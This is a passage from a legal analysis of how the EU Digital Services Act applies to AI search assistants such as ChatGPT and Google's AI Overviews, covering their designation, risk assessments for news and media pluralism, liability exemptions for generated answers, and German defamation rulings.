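People also use "hybrid" in different senses. The Commission seems to mean a chatbot that can also search. Lorente and Gardhouse mean a mixture of search engine and online platform, because any registered user can find and use the custom GPTs that others have made public. They want OpenAI to assess the risks of both parts. The Next Web reports that João Pedro Quintais, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, adds a function closer to a publisher's.

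The Next Web argues that the platform label would have benefited OpenAI by implying that a model's output is third-party material that OpenAI merely hosts. The search-engine label also carries this risk, because the DSA treats search engines as intermediary services too. The Commission avoided calling ChatGPT's answers user content, but it did not say whose content they are.

### Does the designation cover chat without search?

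The Commission designated "ChatGPT", not "ChatGPT search". But the user figures count only search, as an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv, according to PYMNTS. Before the decision, Joris van Hoboken, a law professor in Brussels, had said the Commission could limit a designation to the search function or extend it further.

Earlier designations favour the narrow reading. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service. It designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because of its Channels feature, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). If the Commission treats ChatGPT the same way, a request for the names of candidates in a local election would fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for might not, even if it contained misinformation. The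 Next Web takes this election example from Politico's reporting. Christel Schaldemose, who helped negotiate the DSA for the European Parliament, complained that ChatGPT is "much more than a search engine" and that the strictest duties do not address the risks of the chatbot itself.

Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that OpenAI's risk assessment could cover the chat function even if that function is not itself a search engine. OpenAI must assess the risks of its service and of "related systems", and they think the chat function could be one. They add that a proper assessment of the search function would in any case involve the design of the underlying model, from its training data to its choice of sources. This approach seems more promising than stretching the definition in Article 3(j) to cover answers generated without a search.

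The boundary between search and other uses is hard to draw in practice because ChatGPT itself determines when to search. Lorente and Gardhouse would therefore count all its users towards the threshold. They acknowledge that Article 3(q) poses a difficulty, since it counts people who enter a query and see information that the search engine has indexed. That wording fits ChatGPT when it uses an outside search provider's index, but much less well when it answers from memory.

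Suppose the resident asks how the councillor's case ended and ChatGPT searches the web. The resident then asks, "So should someone like that be on the council?" ChatGPT may reply without a new search, but the articles from the first search are still part of the conversation and may shape the reply. On a strict reading, only the first answer comes from a search engine, although any mistake in it could carry over into the second. The Commission's press release contains no test for such a case.

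### Could a court still reject the label?

News coverage up to December 2026 mentions no lawsuit by OpenAI against the designation. A company normally has two months and ten days after notification to ask the EU's General Court to annul such a decision, so the deadline for a direct challenge has probably passed.

Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI and the Commission had both treated ChatGPT as subject to the general duties of search engines since 2024. That makes a dispute between them less likely, but their agreement cannot settle what Article 3(j) means. Verfassungsblog reported in February 2026 that no court had yet interpreted it for generative AI. The question could reach the Court of Justice another way, for example if the councillor sued, the provider claimed an intermediary's protection and the national court asked for guidance.

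### Where do the other assistants stand?

On the day ChatGPT was designated, the list of very large search engines consisted of Google Search, ChatGPT and Bing. According to PPC Land, the companies had declared 364 million monthly EU users for Google Search and 119 million for Bing, with ChatGPT's figure between the two. Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Perplexity were not listed under their own names.

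AI Overviews and AI Mode are functions of Google Search, so they share its designation. The separate Gemini chatbot does not automatically share it. If an AI Overview wrongly reported that the court had convicted the councillor, the error would occur inside a designated search engine. The same error in the Gemini app would occur outside one, unless the Commission treated the app as a system related to Google Search. Similarly, Copilot's answers within Bing belong to a designated service, while the stand-alone Copilot has no designation of its own.

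Perplexity searches the web for its answers, and Oster and Busch name its search function, alongside ChatGPT's, as one that can meet Article 3(j). By the same test, Claude would qualify only when it searches the web. Neither Perplexity nor Claude needs 45 million users to be a search engine, because that threshold only determines whether the strictest duties apply. Smaller search engines still have general duties under the DSA, including publishing their user numbers. The Commission took notice of ChatGPT because of its published numbers.

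An assistant can come under the DSA without being classified as a search engine. Grok, for example, operates within X, which the Commission supervises as a very large online platform. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems.

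## What must a designated assistant do about false news and media pluralism?

ChatGPT's designation brings it under the DSA's strictest rules, but they don't apply to it yet. The European Commission gives OpenAI four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". That fits Article 33(6) on legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, under which the duties apply four months after the Commission notifies the provider. The exact day depends on when OpenAI received the notification. PPC Land (2026) gave the end of December 2026. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) gave the end of November, which would be a month too early, since the Commission announced the designation on 31 August. Google Search and Bing, which the Commission designated in April 2023, have had the same duties since that summer.

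### Which risks must the provider assess?

Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of their services. Of the four categories of risk, the two most relevant to news are risks to fundamental rights, including "the freedom and pluralism of the media" (Article 34(1)(b)), and risks to civic discourse and elections (Article 34(1)(c)). The Commission's announcement of the designation mentioned fundamental rights, which include media pluralism, but did not name media pluralism specifically.

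Another category is illegal content, which may include the false sentence about the councillor because national defamation law may forbid it. But a lot of false news is lawful. Under Recital 84, providers should therefore also look at information that is not illegal but contributes to a systemic risk, and pay particular attention to misleading content.

In September 2025, the NGO AlgorithmWatch found that several of Google's AI Overviews still named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor, months after he had left office (*Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*). That mistake defames nobody, and a court would have no obvious reason to forbid it. Google would still have to consider how often its system makes such mistakes, especially before an election.

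Article 34 seems to cover text that the provider's own system wrote, though this is open to argument. The test is where the risk comes from. If a search engine's design makes it misreport court verdicts, the risk stems from the design, whoever counts as the author. Vermeulen and Lemoine take a similar view and expect OpenAI's assessment to cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, and how this affects publishers' visibility. Oster and Busch, however, regard generated text as the provider's own content, which the DSA does not govern. Recital 84 also refers to services that people use to "disseminate or amplify" misleading content, which describes social media posts better than generated answers.

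The provider must complete its first risk assessment by the day the duties begin and repeat it at least once a year. It must also do one before deploying any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. AlgorithmWatch argues that Google should therefore have assessed AI Overviews before launching them.

It is less clear whether a new model needs its own assessment. When Google upgraded the model behind its overviews, more answers were correct, but readers could verify fewer of the correct ones from the links. An upgrade can therefore change the risks, but a provider could still argue that a better model inside an existing feature is not a new "functionality".

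### Working through an assessment of source selection

The DSA does not prescribe any measurements. Recital 79 suggests that providers weigh how likely and how severe a harm is, for example by considering how many people it affects, whether it can be reversed and how hard it would be to repair. Recital 84 adds that they should account for local and linguistic differences.

Suppose Google wants to assess how AI Overviews choose news sources in the councillor's region, which has three newspapers, A, B and C. It would start with a sample of real news questions from people in the region, in their own language. For each question, it would record which pages were eligible, which the system retrieved, which passages the model received and which links users saw.

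Outside researchers normally see only the links. Google also needs data on the earlier steps, because a problem at each step needs a different remedy. If newspaper C was never eligible, it may have opted out. If C was eligible but the system rarely retrieved it, the cause is probably the ranking. If the model received C's reporting but the answer linked to A, the answer credited A for C's work.

**Concentration.** Suppose that A, B and C receive 40%, 35% and 25% of visits to local news sites, but 70%, 20% and 10% of the links in overviews. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index is then:

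- Visits: 40² + 35² + 25² = 3,450
- Links: 70² + 20² + 10² = 5,400

The links are 1.57 times as concentrated as the visits, which is also the ratio Carragher found for AI Overviews in the median country. Google should make the same comparison for its ordinary search results. Those may favour A too, so without the comparison Google couldn't tell how much of the concentration comes from the overviews.

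Links matter little if nobody clicks on them, so Google also has to measure visits. Suppose people in the region make 100,000 news searches a month, and every click goes to one of the three newspapers. Suppose also that an overview cuts clicks per search from 0.61 to 0.38, as in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. If every search triggered an overview, the newspapers would lose 23,000 of their 61,000 monthly clicks, or 38%. If only 7.5% of searches did, the rate Xu and colleagues measured for politics in the United States, they would lose about 1,700, or just under 3%.

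An average loss of 3% could include a much larger loss for one newspaper. If C, with a quarter of the clicks, bore the whole loss, it would lose about 11% of its search traffic. Google could measure this by switching overviews off for a random group of users and counting visits to each outlet. Agarwal and Sen did much the same from outside Google, but with far fewer people than Google could include.

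**Errors.** Google would also have to check the answers against their sources and report error rates by language and type of question. A wrong closing time for polling stations, shown to 50,000 people on election day, would be severe because nobody can undo the harm after the polls close. The false claim that the councillor was convicted might reach only a few dozen people. It would seriously harm the councillor, but it would score low on the number of people affected unless Google found that its system regularly confuses people who share a surname.

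The hardest part would be drawing a conclusion about pluralism from these numbers. An 11% loss of search traffic may barely affect a newspaper funded by subscriptions but put one that relies on advertising out of business. Google doesn't have the newspapers' accounts, so it would need to ask them. Recital 90 supports this, since it calls on providers to involve, where appropriate, representatives of the groups their services affect.

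### What must the provider do about the risks it finds?

Under the recitals, the mitigation measures in Article 35 should be reasonable, proportionate and effective, and providers should give particular consideration to freedom of expression. The regulation's examples include changes to a service's design, tests of its algorithms and "improving the visibility of authoritative information sources".

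Giving authoritative sources more visibility to counter false news could reduce media pluralism. If Google treated A as the most authoritative newspaper, links would become even more concentrated. Accuracy might not improve much either, since Xu and colleagues found that credible sources do little to prevent unsupported claims.

Checking each generated sentence against the passage it is based on would address the councillor's problem more directly. Google could also show only ordinary search results when someone asks about criminal proceedings against a named person. This would prevent the false sentence, but it would also remove many correct answers and probably send some readers back to the newspapers.

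Google seems to have used a broad version of this second measure. According to AlgorithmWatch, Google claimed it would not show overviews for news or political topics. But AlgorithmWatch easily got overviews when it searched for information about the German government in September 2025. In later tests, the overviews appeared less often. AlgorithmWatch didn't know whether Google was responding to a complaint or had changed the system for another reason.

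**Audits.** Article 37 requires independent audits, which PPC Land describes as annual. The auditor can demand data about the algorithms and draw on studies by outside researchers, then gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The DSA sets no maximum error rate for news answers and no minimum number of sources. An auditor can therefore say that Google failed to measure a risk or ignored what it found, but has no legal benchmark for accepting a 3% rate of contradicted claims and rejecting a 5% rate.

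A provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to 6% of its global annual revenue, according to The Next Web. In May 2026 the Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks from illegal products. That decision came almost exactly two years after Temu's designation, according to PPC Land's timeline. At the same pace, a decision on ChatGPT would come around the end of August 2028. It might well take longer, because it is easier to establish that a product is illegal than that a search engine has harmed media pluralism.

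### What has happened to the complaints about AI Overviews?

The first major complaint under the DSA came from Germany. *German media groups file complaint against Google AI Overviews* (Brooker, 2025) reported on 19 September 2025 that an alliance of media associations, journalists' unions and NGOs had complained to the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator for the DSA. The alliance included the newspaper publishers' association BDZV, the German Journalists' Association and AlgorithmWatch. It argued that Google's AI Overviews keep readers from clicking through to news sites, compete with journalism and take away the advertising income that pays for it. It wanted the Commission to open proceedings against Google.

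Heise's *AI summaries* describes a second argument, that Google's technology is opaque and spreads "incorrect or fabricated content". Heise discloses that it belongs to some of the associations behind the complaint. Both the publishers and Google have money at stake, but the experimental evidence on clicks supports the publishers at least on the loss of traffic.

In October 2025 the Italian publishers' association, FIEG, took a similar complaint to AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator. According to The Decoder's *Italy's publishers file a complaint against Google's AI Overviews over news visibility*, FIEG argued that overviews push journalism further down the page and so violate the DSA. A European publishers' association was backing similar complaints in other countries to get the EU to act.

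Neither complaint had led to formal DSA proceedings against Google by 6 November 2026, when the European Commission last updated its *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* (very large online platforms and search engines). The Commission lists four requests for information for Google Search, the latest from 10 October 2025. Bing has also had four, the latest in September 2025. A request for information is a preliminary step, and the Commission can send one without suspecting a breach.

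Complaining to the national regulator does not look promising. PPC Land reports that the German regulator acted on only 1.3% of the DSA complaints it received in its first year. In this case the regulator would need the Commission anyway. The Commission supervises the largest services, and the alliance expected no other body to act against Google.

Google disputes that overviews harm publishers. According to a press release from AlgorithmWatch, Google says it carried out the risk assessments that the DSA requires for AI Overviews. Oliver Marsh, AlgorithmWatch's head of tech research, called the details "mysterious". Google's results could settle much of the dispute if it measured the effect on news sites. If it didn't, the complainants would have a strong case under Article 34 without having to prove that any newspaper was harmed.

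### Can researchers get the figures?

Vetted researchers can apply through the national regulator for a company's internal data under Article 40(4). Recital 97 limits the company's ability to refuse on commercial grounds, though the regulator must still protect trade secrets and personal data. Researchers who meet fewer conditions can use publicly accessible data under Article 40(12).

AlgorithmWatch used the first route in October 2025, the week that route opened. It applied for data on how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stay on the results page and read the overview. The application went to the German regulator, which had to check whether it met the requirements. AlgorithmWatch had tried once before, in February 2024, with a request about chatbots ahead of the European elections, but the rules did not come fully into effect for another 20 months.

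Vermeulen and Lemoine described the investigation as under way in September 2026 and mentioned no results. Other applicants in Germany have struggled. By the end of 2025, researchers had withdrawn six of the eight applications the regulator had received, according to PPC Land.

From January 2027 researchers will be able to ask OpenAI for the same kind of data. They will probably depend on the slower route even more than with Google. The recitals give posts on public pages and in public groups as examples of publicly accessible data, but ChatGPT normally shows an answer only to the person who asked. Without internal data, researchers can put their own questions to ChatGPT, as they do now, but they can't see the answers other users received.

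### Why can't the councillor simply report the answer?

The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) gave "removing illegal content" as an example of the rules ChatGPT will have to follow. Several of the DSA's duties apply only to certain kinds of service, so the councillor can't assume from this example that OpenAI must delete the false sentence once someone reports it.

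| Duty | Services it covers | Does it bind a designated search engine? |
|---|---|---|
| Report what it did in response to an official order against illegal content (Article 9) | All intermediaries | Yes |
| Give users a contact point that isn't purely automated (Article 12) | All intermediaries | Yes |
| Let anyone report illegal content, and decide on the report (Article 16) | Hosting services | Only if it is also a hosting service |
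| Handle complaints about its decisions and take part in out-of-court settlement (Articles 20 and 21) | Online platforms | Only if it is also an online platform |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo audits, give researchers data (Articles 34, 35, 37 and 40) | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes |

A designated search engine that is not also a host must therefore assess the risk that it spreads illegal content, but Article 16 does not require it to give people a way to report that content. If a defamatory post appeared on a social network, the councillor could report it, receive a decision and challenge that decision. If ChatGPT produced the same statement, the councillor would have none of these rights unless OpenAI's service also counted as hosting.

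Lorente and Gardhouse think it does, because ChatGPT stores users' prompts. Even then, Article 16 would not suit ChatGPT well. A notice has to identify the exact electronic location of the content, such as its web address, and the provider then decides whether to remove it. ChatGPT writes a new answer each time, so OpenAI could delete the reported conversation and ChatGPT could still tell the next person that the court convicted the councillor. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to stop ChatGPT from making the claim in any wording.

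The Commission could partly close this gap through Article 35. The recitals list better and faster handling of notices as a possible mitigation measure, so the Commission could press a search engine to set up a correction procedure for generated answers. But that procedure would be there to reduce a systemic risk, and the councillor would still have no personal right under Article 16 to a decision.

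The public might not learn much about such corrections either. Very large search engines must publish figures on content moderation at least every six months, but the DSA defines moderation as action against information that users provide. On a strict reading, OpenAI would not have to count the false sentences it blocks if its own model wrote them.

The EU's AI Act is unlikely to help with everyday news errors. It too requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess systemic risks, but The Next Web reports that the experts advising on those rules singled out dangers such as biological weapons, autonomous hacking and large-scale manipulation. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now criticised the guidance for focusing more on existential risks than on fundamental rights.

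The councillor can write to OpenAI's contact point, but Article 12 guarantees only a means of communication, not a correction. A court order would be much more useful, because Article 9 would require OpenAI to tell the court what it had done to comply. The legal grounds for the order have to come from outside the DSA, in this case mainly from national defamation law.

A voter who was told the wrong closing time for the polls may have no legal grounds to have the answer retracted. Article 3(h) of the DSA defines illegal content as information that breaks EU law or the law of a member state, so a falsehood that was lawful before the DSA remains lawful under it. The Commission can fine a search engine for ignoring the risk that its system misinforms voters, even though no court could order it to retract the individual answer.

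## Do the liability exemptions for intermediaries cover a generated answer?

If the councillor sues for damages, the provider may reply that EU law exempts it from liability. Articles 4 to 6 of the DSA protect companies that carry other people's information, and the DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary. But that doesn't mean the protection covers a sentence the company's own model wrote.

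### What the exemptions require

| Article | Protected activity | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (mere conduit) | Transmitting a user's information, or giving access to a network | The provider does not start the transmission, choose the receiver, or select or modify the information |
| 5 (caching) | Keeping temporary copies to speed up transmission to other users | The provider does not modify the information, and removes its copy quickly once it knows that the original has gone or that an authority has ordered its removal |
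| 6 (hosting) | Storing a user's information at the user's request | The provider does not know of the illegal content, or acts quickly to remove it once it does |

All three articles limit the exemptions to "information provided by a recipient of the service", except for companies that merely give access to a network. OpenAI or Google would therefore have to show that somebody else supplied the false sentence and that its own activity fits one of the rows in the table.

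Being a search engine does not in itself exempt a service from liability. Recital 28 lists search engines among the services that can benefit from the exemptions, but only to the extent that they qualify as conduit, caching or hosting services. ChatGPT's designation as a search engine gave OpenAI extra duties but no exemption.

Losing an exemption doesn't by itself make a provider liable. Recital 17 leaves whether it is liable to other EU law and to national law. The law firm Matheson points out in *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms* that a provider without the exemption can still dispute fault, causation or illegality.

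### Who supplied the false sentence?

Under the DSA, a recipient is anyone who uses an intermediary service, including to look for information, so the resident is a recipient. But the resident supplied a question, not the statement that the court convicted the councillor. The provider would have a better argument if the resident had pasted a neighbour's false post into the chat and asked for a translation. A loaded question falls in between. If the resident asks "What sentence did the councillor get?" and the assistant answers "two years", the false assumption came from the resident, but the answer confirms it and adds a detail.

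The newspaper might also be a recipient, because the definition includes those who use a service to make information accessible, and a newspaper arguably does that when it lets Google index its site. But it hasn't asked Google to store its article in the way Article 6 requires, and its article reported an acquittal. The outlet that covered the contractor's trial didn't write the false sentence either.

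That leaves the provider as the source of the answer, and recital 18 rules out the exemptions for information supplied "not by the recipient of the service but by the provider". Oster and Busch treat generated answers as the provider's own content. They find this most obvious when the assistant invents a statement, because a court then has no third-party content to attribute it to. They take the same view of accurate summaries. If an assistant condenses an academic article into bullet points, they argue, the result is no longer the academic's text, and the academic might well disagree with it.

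Their exception for marked quotations extends to any answer in which users can clearly see that the assistant is only reproducing someone else's content.

### Neutral or active?

Even if a court decided that the newspapers had supplied the information, the provider would still have to show that it played a neutral role. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) developed this test in *Google France* (2010), which concerned search advertising, and *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), which concerned an online marketplace. A host keeps its exemption if its conduct is purely technical, automatic and passive, but loses it if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of the information or control over it.

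An assistant is automatic. Nobody at Google reads an overview before it appears, so Google could say it knows nothing about the councillor. It could also cite *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), in which the CJEU accepted that a platform can remain neutral while recommending videos based on users' profiles or preferences.

A judgment of 16 June 2026 makes the hosting exemption much harder to claim. The case concerned Coyote, a French driving-assistance service that collects users' reports of roadside checks and broadcasts them to other drivers. In its press release *Information society services* (2026), the CJEU explains that a provider exercises control over information if its algorithm determines under what conditions, how and in what order of priority the service rebroadcasts it. Such a provider cannot use the exemption.

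According to the law firm De Bandt's analysis, *Joined cases WebGroup (C-188/24) and Coyote (C-190/24)*, either knowledge of the information or control over it is enough for a company to lose the exemption. A company with control therefore loses it even if no employee sees the information. Coyote's algorithm combined users' reports, discarded unconfirmed ones and generated traffic information from the rest. Advocate General Szpunar, who advised the court, thought this produced a new body of information.

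Like Coyote, an assistant selects and combines reports, but it also writes new sentences, which can contradict the reports. The comparison is limited because the CJEU was interpreting the e-Commerce Directive, the 2000 EU law from which the DSA took its exemptions, and left the French court to decide whether Coyote had control. De Bandt and Matheson also describe a narrower rule than the press release does. On their reading, an algorithm that merely categorises and indexes information remains neutral, and the provider loses its exemption only if the algorithm also determines, in the provider's own interest, what reaches users and how.

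A month later the CJEU decided a case about what Google knew of videos on YouTube. Italy's communications regulator had fined Google €750,000 over videos promoting gambling by a creator with whom it shared advertising revenue, according to the court's press release *Multimedia platforms* (2026). Before agreeing to such a partnership, Google examined the channel's main theme, its most-viewed and newest videos, and its metadata. The CJEU held that Google therefore knew the essential content and was no longer neutral, according to Matheson. An AI company that reviewed a newspaper's articles before licensing them might face the same argument, even for passages its assistant quotes word for word.

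### From quotation to invention

The rules lead to different results depending on what the assistant does with the articles:

| Use of the articles | Example | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Marked quotation | The newspaper reports: "The court cleared the councillor of fraud." | The newspaper's content, but the provider must still fit one of the exemptions |
| Close paraphrase | The court found the councillor not guilty of fraud. | Probably the provider's own content |
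| Synthesis | Two local fraud trials have ended, one in an acquittal and one in a conviction. | The provider's own content; if not, selecting and combining the reports suggests an active role |
| Invention | The court convicted the councillor of fraud. | The provider's own content |

Even a perfect quotation is exempt only if courts interpret Article 4, 5 or 6 broadly enough to cover search engines in general. Article 4 doesn't protect a company that selects the information it transmits, and an assistant selects the passages it quotes. Article 5 protects copies made solely to make onward transmission more efficient or secure, and an index that a system searches for evidence doesn't fit that description well. Article 6 applies only to information stored on request.

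An accurate quotation can also mislead. If the assistant takes "The defendant received a two-year sentence" from the report on the contractor and quotes it under the councillor's name, every quoted word comes from a newspaper, but the provider's system has created a false claim by placing the sentence under the wrong name.

If an answer closely paraphrases a report, the provider could try to rely on recital 21, which allows a conduit or cache to make technical changes to information if they do not alter its integrity. Replacing "cleared" with "found not guilty" arguably leaves the report's integrity intact. But the recital concerns changes made during transmission or access, and it is hard to classify a rewritten sentence as such a change.

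Oster and Busch infer from the bans on modification in Articles 4 and 5 that a provider that alters information counts as the content provider for all of it, not only for the part it altered. This probably goes too far. A provider that breaks a condition loses the exemption, but under recital 17 the exemptions don't determine who is liable when no exemption applies.

### When does a company adopt someone else's words?

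German courts treat a third party's statement as a website operator's own if a reasonable average user, considering all the circumstances, would see it that way. This doctrine is called *Zu-eigen-Machen*, or adoption. Typically, the operator has fitted the statement into its own line of thought, so that the whole appears to be its own. An operator can also adopt users' posts by visibly taking responsibility for them or by checking their content.

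A disclaimer in the terms of use doesn't prevent adoption. Google's warning that overviews make mistakes would presumably help even less, because it concerns whether the text is accurate, not who wrote it. But German courts apply the doctrine with restraint. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held in 2018 that a search engine does not adopt the results it displays.

Oster and Busch use adoption as a fallback argument. Even if a court regarded a generated answer as third-party content, they would attribute it to the provider, because the assistant rewords and reformats the content and sometimes combines unrelated material. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, applies the term "adoption" to the Munich judgment against Google. The doctrine fits that case awkwardly, because an invented sentence has no earlier author from whom Google could have adopted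 it.

Adoption is most useful for sentences that have a source. "The court cleared the councillor" reads like the assistant's own statement, whereas "The local newspaper reports that the court cleared the councillor" attributes it to the newspaper. It is uncertain whether that attribution is enough. Oster and Busch give a marked quotation only as an example of their exception, so reported speech might also qualify, but they treat a bullet-point version of a Wikipedia article as the provider's own content.

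The CJEU has not taken over this German doctrine. A German court can use it to decide who made a statement under national law, but not to decide the scope of an EU exemption. Oster and Busch expect both tests to give the same result in practice, because a company that adopts a statement will usually also have played an active role.

An operator also goes beyond the role of an intermediary if it checks other people's information for completeness and accuracy, or selects it editorially. This could discourage providers from checking anything. Article 7 of the DSA reduces the problem, since a provider doesn't lose an exemption solely because it looks for illegal content in good faith or takes measures that EU law requires. If Google checked generated sentences against their sources to reduce systemic risks, a court couldn't deny it an exemption for that reason alone, but it could still do so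 because Google wrote the sentences.

### The case for treating a summary as search

The opposing view is that a summary with links is a page of search results in another format. Article 3(j) allows results "in any format", the resident chose the subject, and the facts come from pages that other people wrote. On this view, Google is only answering the question and takes no position on the councillor. It can't check millions of answers in advance, so, like a host, it should have to act only once somebody reports an error.

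German case law offers some support for extending the hosting exemption to generated answers. In its *Autocomplete* ruling on Google's search suggestions, the Federal Court of Justice attributed the suggestions to Google but required it to check them only after a complaint. Oster and Busch read this as, in effect, applying the hosting exemption by analogy. They think the reasoning could carry over to AI search with some modifications, though only the CJEU could finally decide that.

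Few of the scholars who want to classify assistants as search engines or hosts take the argument this far. Even Lorente and Gardhouse, who class ChatGPT as a hosting service, accept that the model produces the output. Oster and Busch set out the analogy in detail but don't think Articles 4 to 6 apply directly. Wolfgang Schulz, who directs a media research institute in Hamburg, said at a symposium in June 2026 that generative AI increasingly challenges the distinction between original and third-party content, according to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Where Search and AI Converge* (2026).

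The argument from format is weak in the councillor's case. Article 3(j) defines which services are search engines, not who supplied a particular statement. Even if a faithful summary might count as a search result in prose, the false sentence can't, because no page in the results contains it.

The argument about workload is better. A provider that is liable for every sentence may stop answering questions about people involved in court cases, and the public would lose many correct answers. But Oster and Busch say a court would need at least two analogies to turn this argument into an exemption. One would extend the rule for users' information to information that no user supplied, and another would extend the rule for hosts to search engines. Courts use analogy to fill gaps that lawmakers left by oversight. Lawmakers didn't foresee AI search, but they considered providers that supply information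 themselves, and in recital 18 they excluded that information from the exemptions.

### Can one service be both intermediary and speaker?

The Commission treats ChatGPT as an intermediary, while Oster and Busch would treat OpenAI as the speaker of ChatGPT's answers. These views are compatible because the duty to assess systemic risks applies to a service, while the exemptions apply to particular information. Recital 18 refers to information that comes from "the provider of the intermediary service itself", so lawmakers evidently thought an intermediary could also be a speaker.

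Online newspapers already act as both publisher and host. In *Papasavvas* (2014), the CJEU refused the exemptions to a company that posted its newspaper online, because it knew and controlled what it published. The same company may qualify for an exemption as the host of readers' comments below its articles. A search page with an AI Overview also combines both roles, but it contains only a small amount of the provider's own text and consists mostly of links to other people's work.

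On this approach, Google would answer for the sentence about the conviction under ordinary law, even without prior notice. If the councillor complained instead about a defamatory article behind one of the links, the law would treat Google like a conventional search engine. The ban on general monitoring in Article 8 covers information that providers "transmit or store", and Matheson concludes from the Coyote judgment that a provider without the hosting exemption can't invoke the ban. A court might therefore require systematic checks of generated text, but not of every page in Google's index.

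Oster and Busch reach a similar solution, but they also argue that the DSA's purpose favours subjecting AI search to its procedures for reporting illegal content, even where the text is the provider's own.

Links and text can't always be separated. A link cited as evidence for "convicted" is part of the statement under Oster and Busch's own test, and a misplaced quotation takes its false meaning from the text around it. Links may also lose protection under the Coyote judgment. An assistant that shows three sources out of dozens determines which articles reach the reader and in what order, which seems much like control. Google could answer that ranking pages by relevance is mere indexing. That argument is convincing for a list of results that users can scroll through, but less so for a few links the system chose to accompany its own text.

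*Google France*, *L'Oréal*, *YouTube and Cyando* and the two judgments of summer 2026 all concerned information that customers or users had supplied. A German case about generated statements could bring the question to the CJEU. Vetrugno reports that the Higher Regional Court in Hamm ruled in May 2026 under unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. If that appeal depended on an unsettled point about the exemptions, the Federal Court, as a court of last instance, would normally have to refer the point to the CJEU.

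### What Russmedia adds

The councillor may be able to avoid the dispute over the exemptions by relying on data-protection law. In 2018 an unknown person placed an advertisement on Russmedia's Romanian online marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia deleted it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian appeal court regarded Russmedia as a mere host and rejected her claim.

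In December 2025 the CJEU disagreed. It held that Russmedia was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement, meaning it shared responsibility for how and why the data appeared online (press release *Data protection*, 2025). Russmedia could not use the hosting exemption to avoid its duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

An AI company would find it harder than Russmedia to deny responsibility, because its own system wrote the text. A false statement that a court convicted the councillor is still personal data. The GDPR requires controllers to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, and it gives people a right to compensation for damage from violations. Even if the CJEU extended the hosting exemption to generated answers, the exemption shouldn't block a GDPR claim. The CJEU decided *Russmedia* under the old directive, but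 Article 2(4) of the DSA also leaves data-protection law unaffected.

The judgment required Russmedia to identify advertisements with sensitive data before publication and check who had placed them. The GDPR's list of sensitive data includes information about a person's sex life but not criminal convictions, which have a separate rule. The councillor therefore can't assume that a provider must run the same checks before an answer appears.

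Some commentators saw *Russmedia* as the end of the hosting exemption. The law firm VISCHER, in *ECJ Russmedia ruling* (2025), thinks they misunderstand the court's reasoning. Matheson likewise reads the judgment as protecting the GDPR from the exemption without narrowing the exemption. The provider could still invoke the exemption against a claim under national defamation law, but it would have to argue that somebody else supplied the sentence.

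## Who is liable in Europe when a generated summary defames someone?

If the DSA exemptions don't protect the provider, national law decides whether the councillor can stop the false sentence and win damages. The most detailed rulings so far come from Germany, where the claim rests on the personality right, which protects a person's reputation and, in a narrower commercial form, a company's.

German courts distinguish direct from indirect infringers. A direct infringer violates a person's rights by its own act, as a newspaper does when it prints a false accusation. An indirect infringer, such as a search engine that links to the accusation, contributes to someone else's violation and is usually liable only after breaching a duty to check. On 28 May 2026, LG München I (case 26 O 869/26) held that Google was a direct infringer because of two AI Overviews. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google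 liable for AI Overviews defamation* calls it the first German ruling of its kind.

### The Munich case

The claimants were a publishing house with 12 brands and an online shop, and its subsidiary, which mainly publishes books and magazines on technology and history. When someone typed the business's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam".

On 20 January 2026 this search produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. According to the text reproduced by LG München I, the overview listed subscription traps, letters from debt collectors, paid digital content that customers couldn't open, and frequent name changes. It then advised readers not to pay unjustified demands and to find a specialist lawyer. A second overview, on 26 January, also began with "Yes" and also listed unexpected invoices for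 "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that many people couldn't remember.

Both overviews connected the publishers with two other firms. The publishers submitted a sworn statement that no such connection existed, and none of the linked pages mentioned one. One of those pages, a law firm's warning about somebody else, didn't mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February the search still produced a largely similar overview. On 24 February Google asked for more information. By the hearing on 23 April the text had changed, but Google hadn't signed the undertaking the publishers wanted.

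### Two precedents from the Federal Court of Justice

Google argued that it was at most an indirect infringer. Both sides cited two earlier rulings by the Federal Court of Justice (BGH).

In BGH's *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013), the founder of a company selling food supplements and cosmetics sued because Google completed his name with "Scientology" and "fraud". The appeal court in Cologne dismissed the case because it thought a suggestion only told users what other people had typed, or which words appeared on linked pages. The BGH disagreed, reasoning that people expect suggestions to have some factual connection with the name, so "fraud" after a name implies that the person has something to do with fraud. Google's program had combined the words, so the BGH classed the suggestions as Google's own content and denied Google the exemption for hosts.

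The BGH nevertheless limited Google's potential liability to failing to take adequate precautions. It didn't fault Google for developing the software, which was a legitimate business and produced harmful combinations only because of what users had typed. Once the person affected reported a violation, Google therefore had to act and prevent such violations in future. The BGH sent the case back to Cologne for a new decision.

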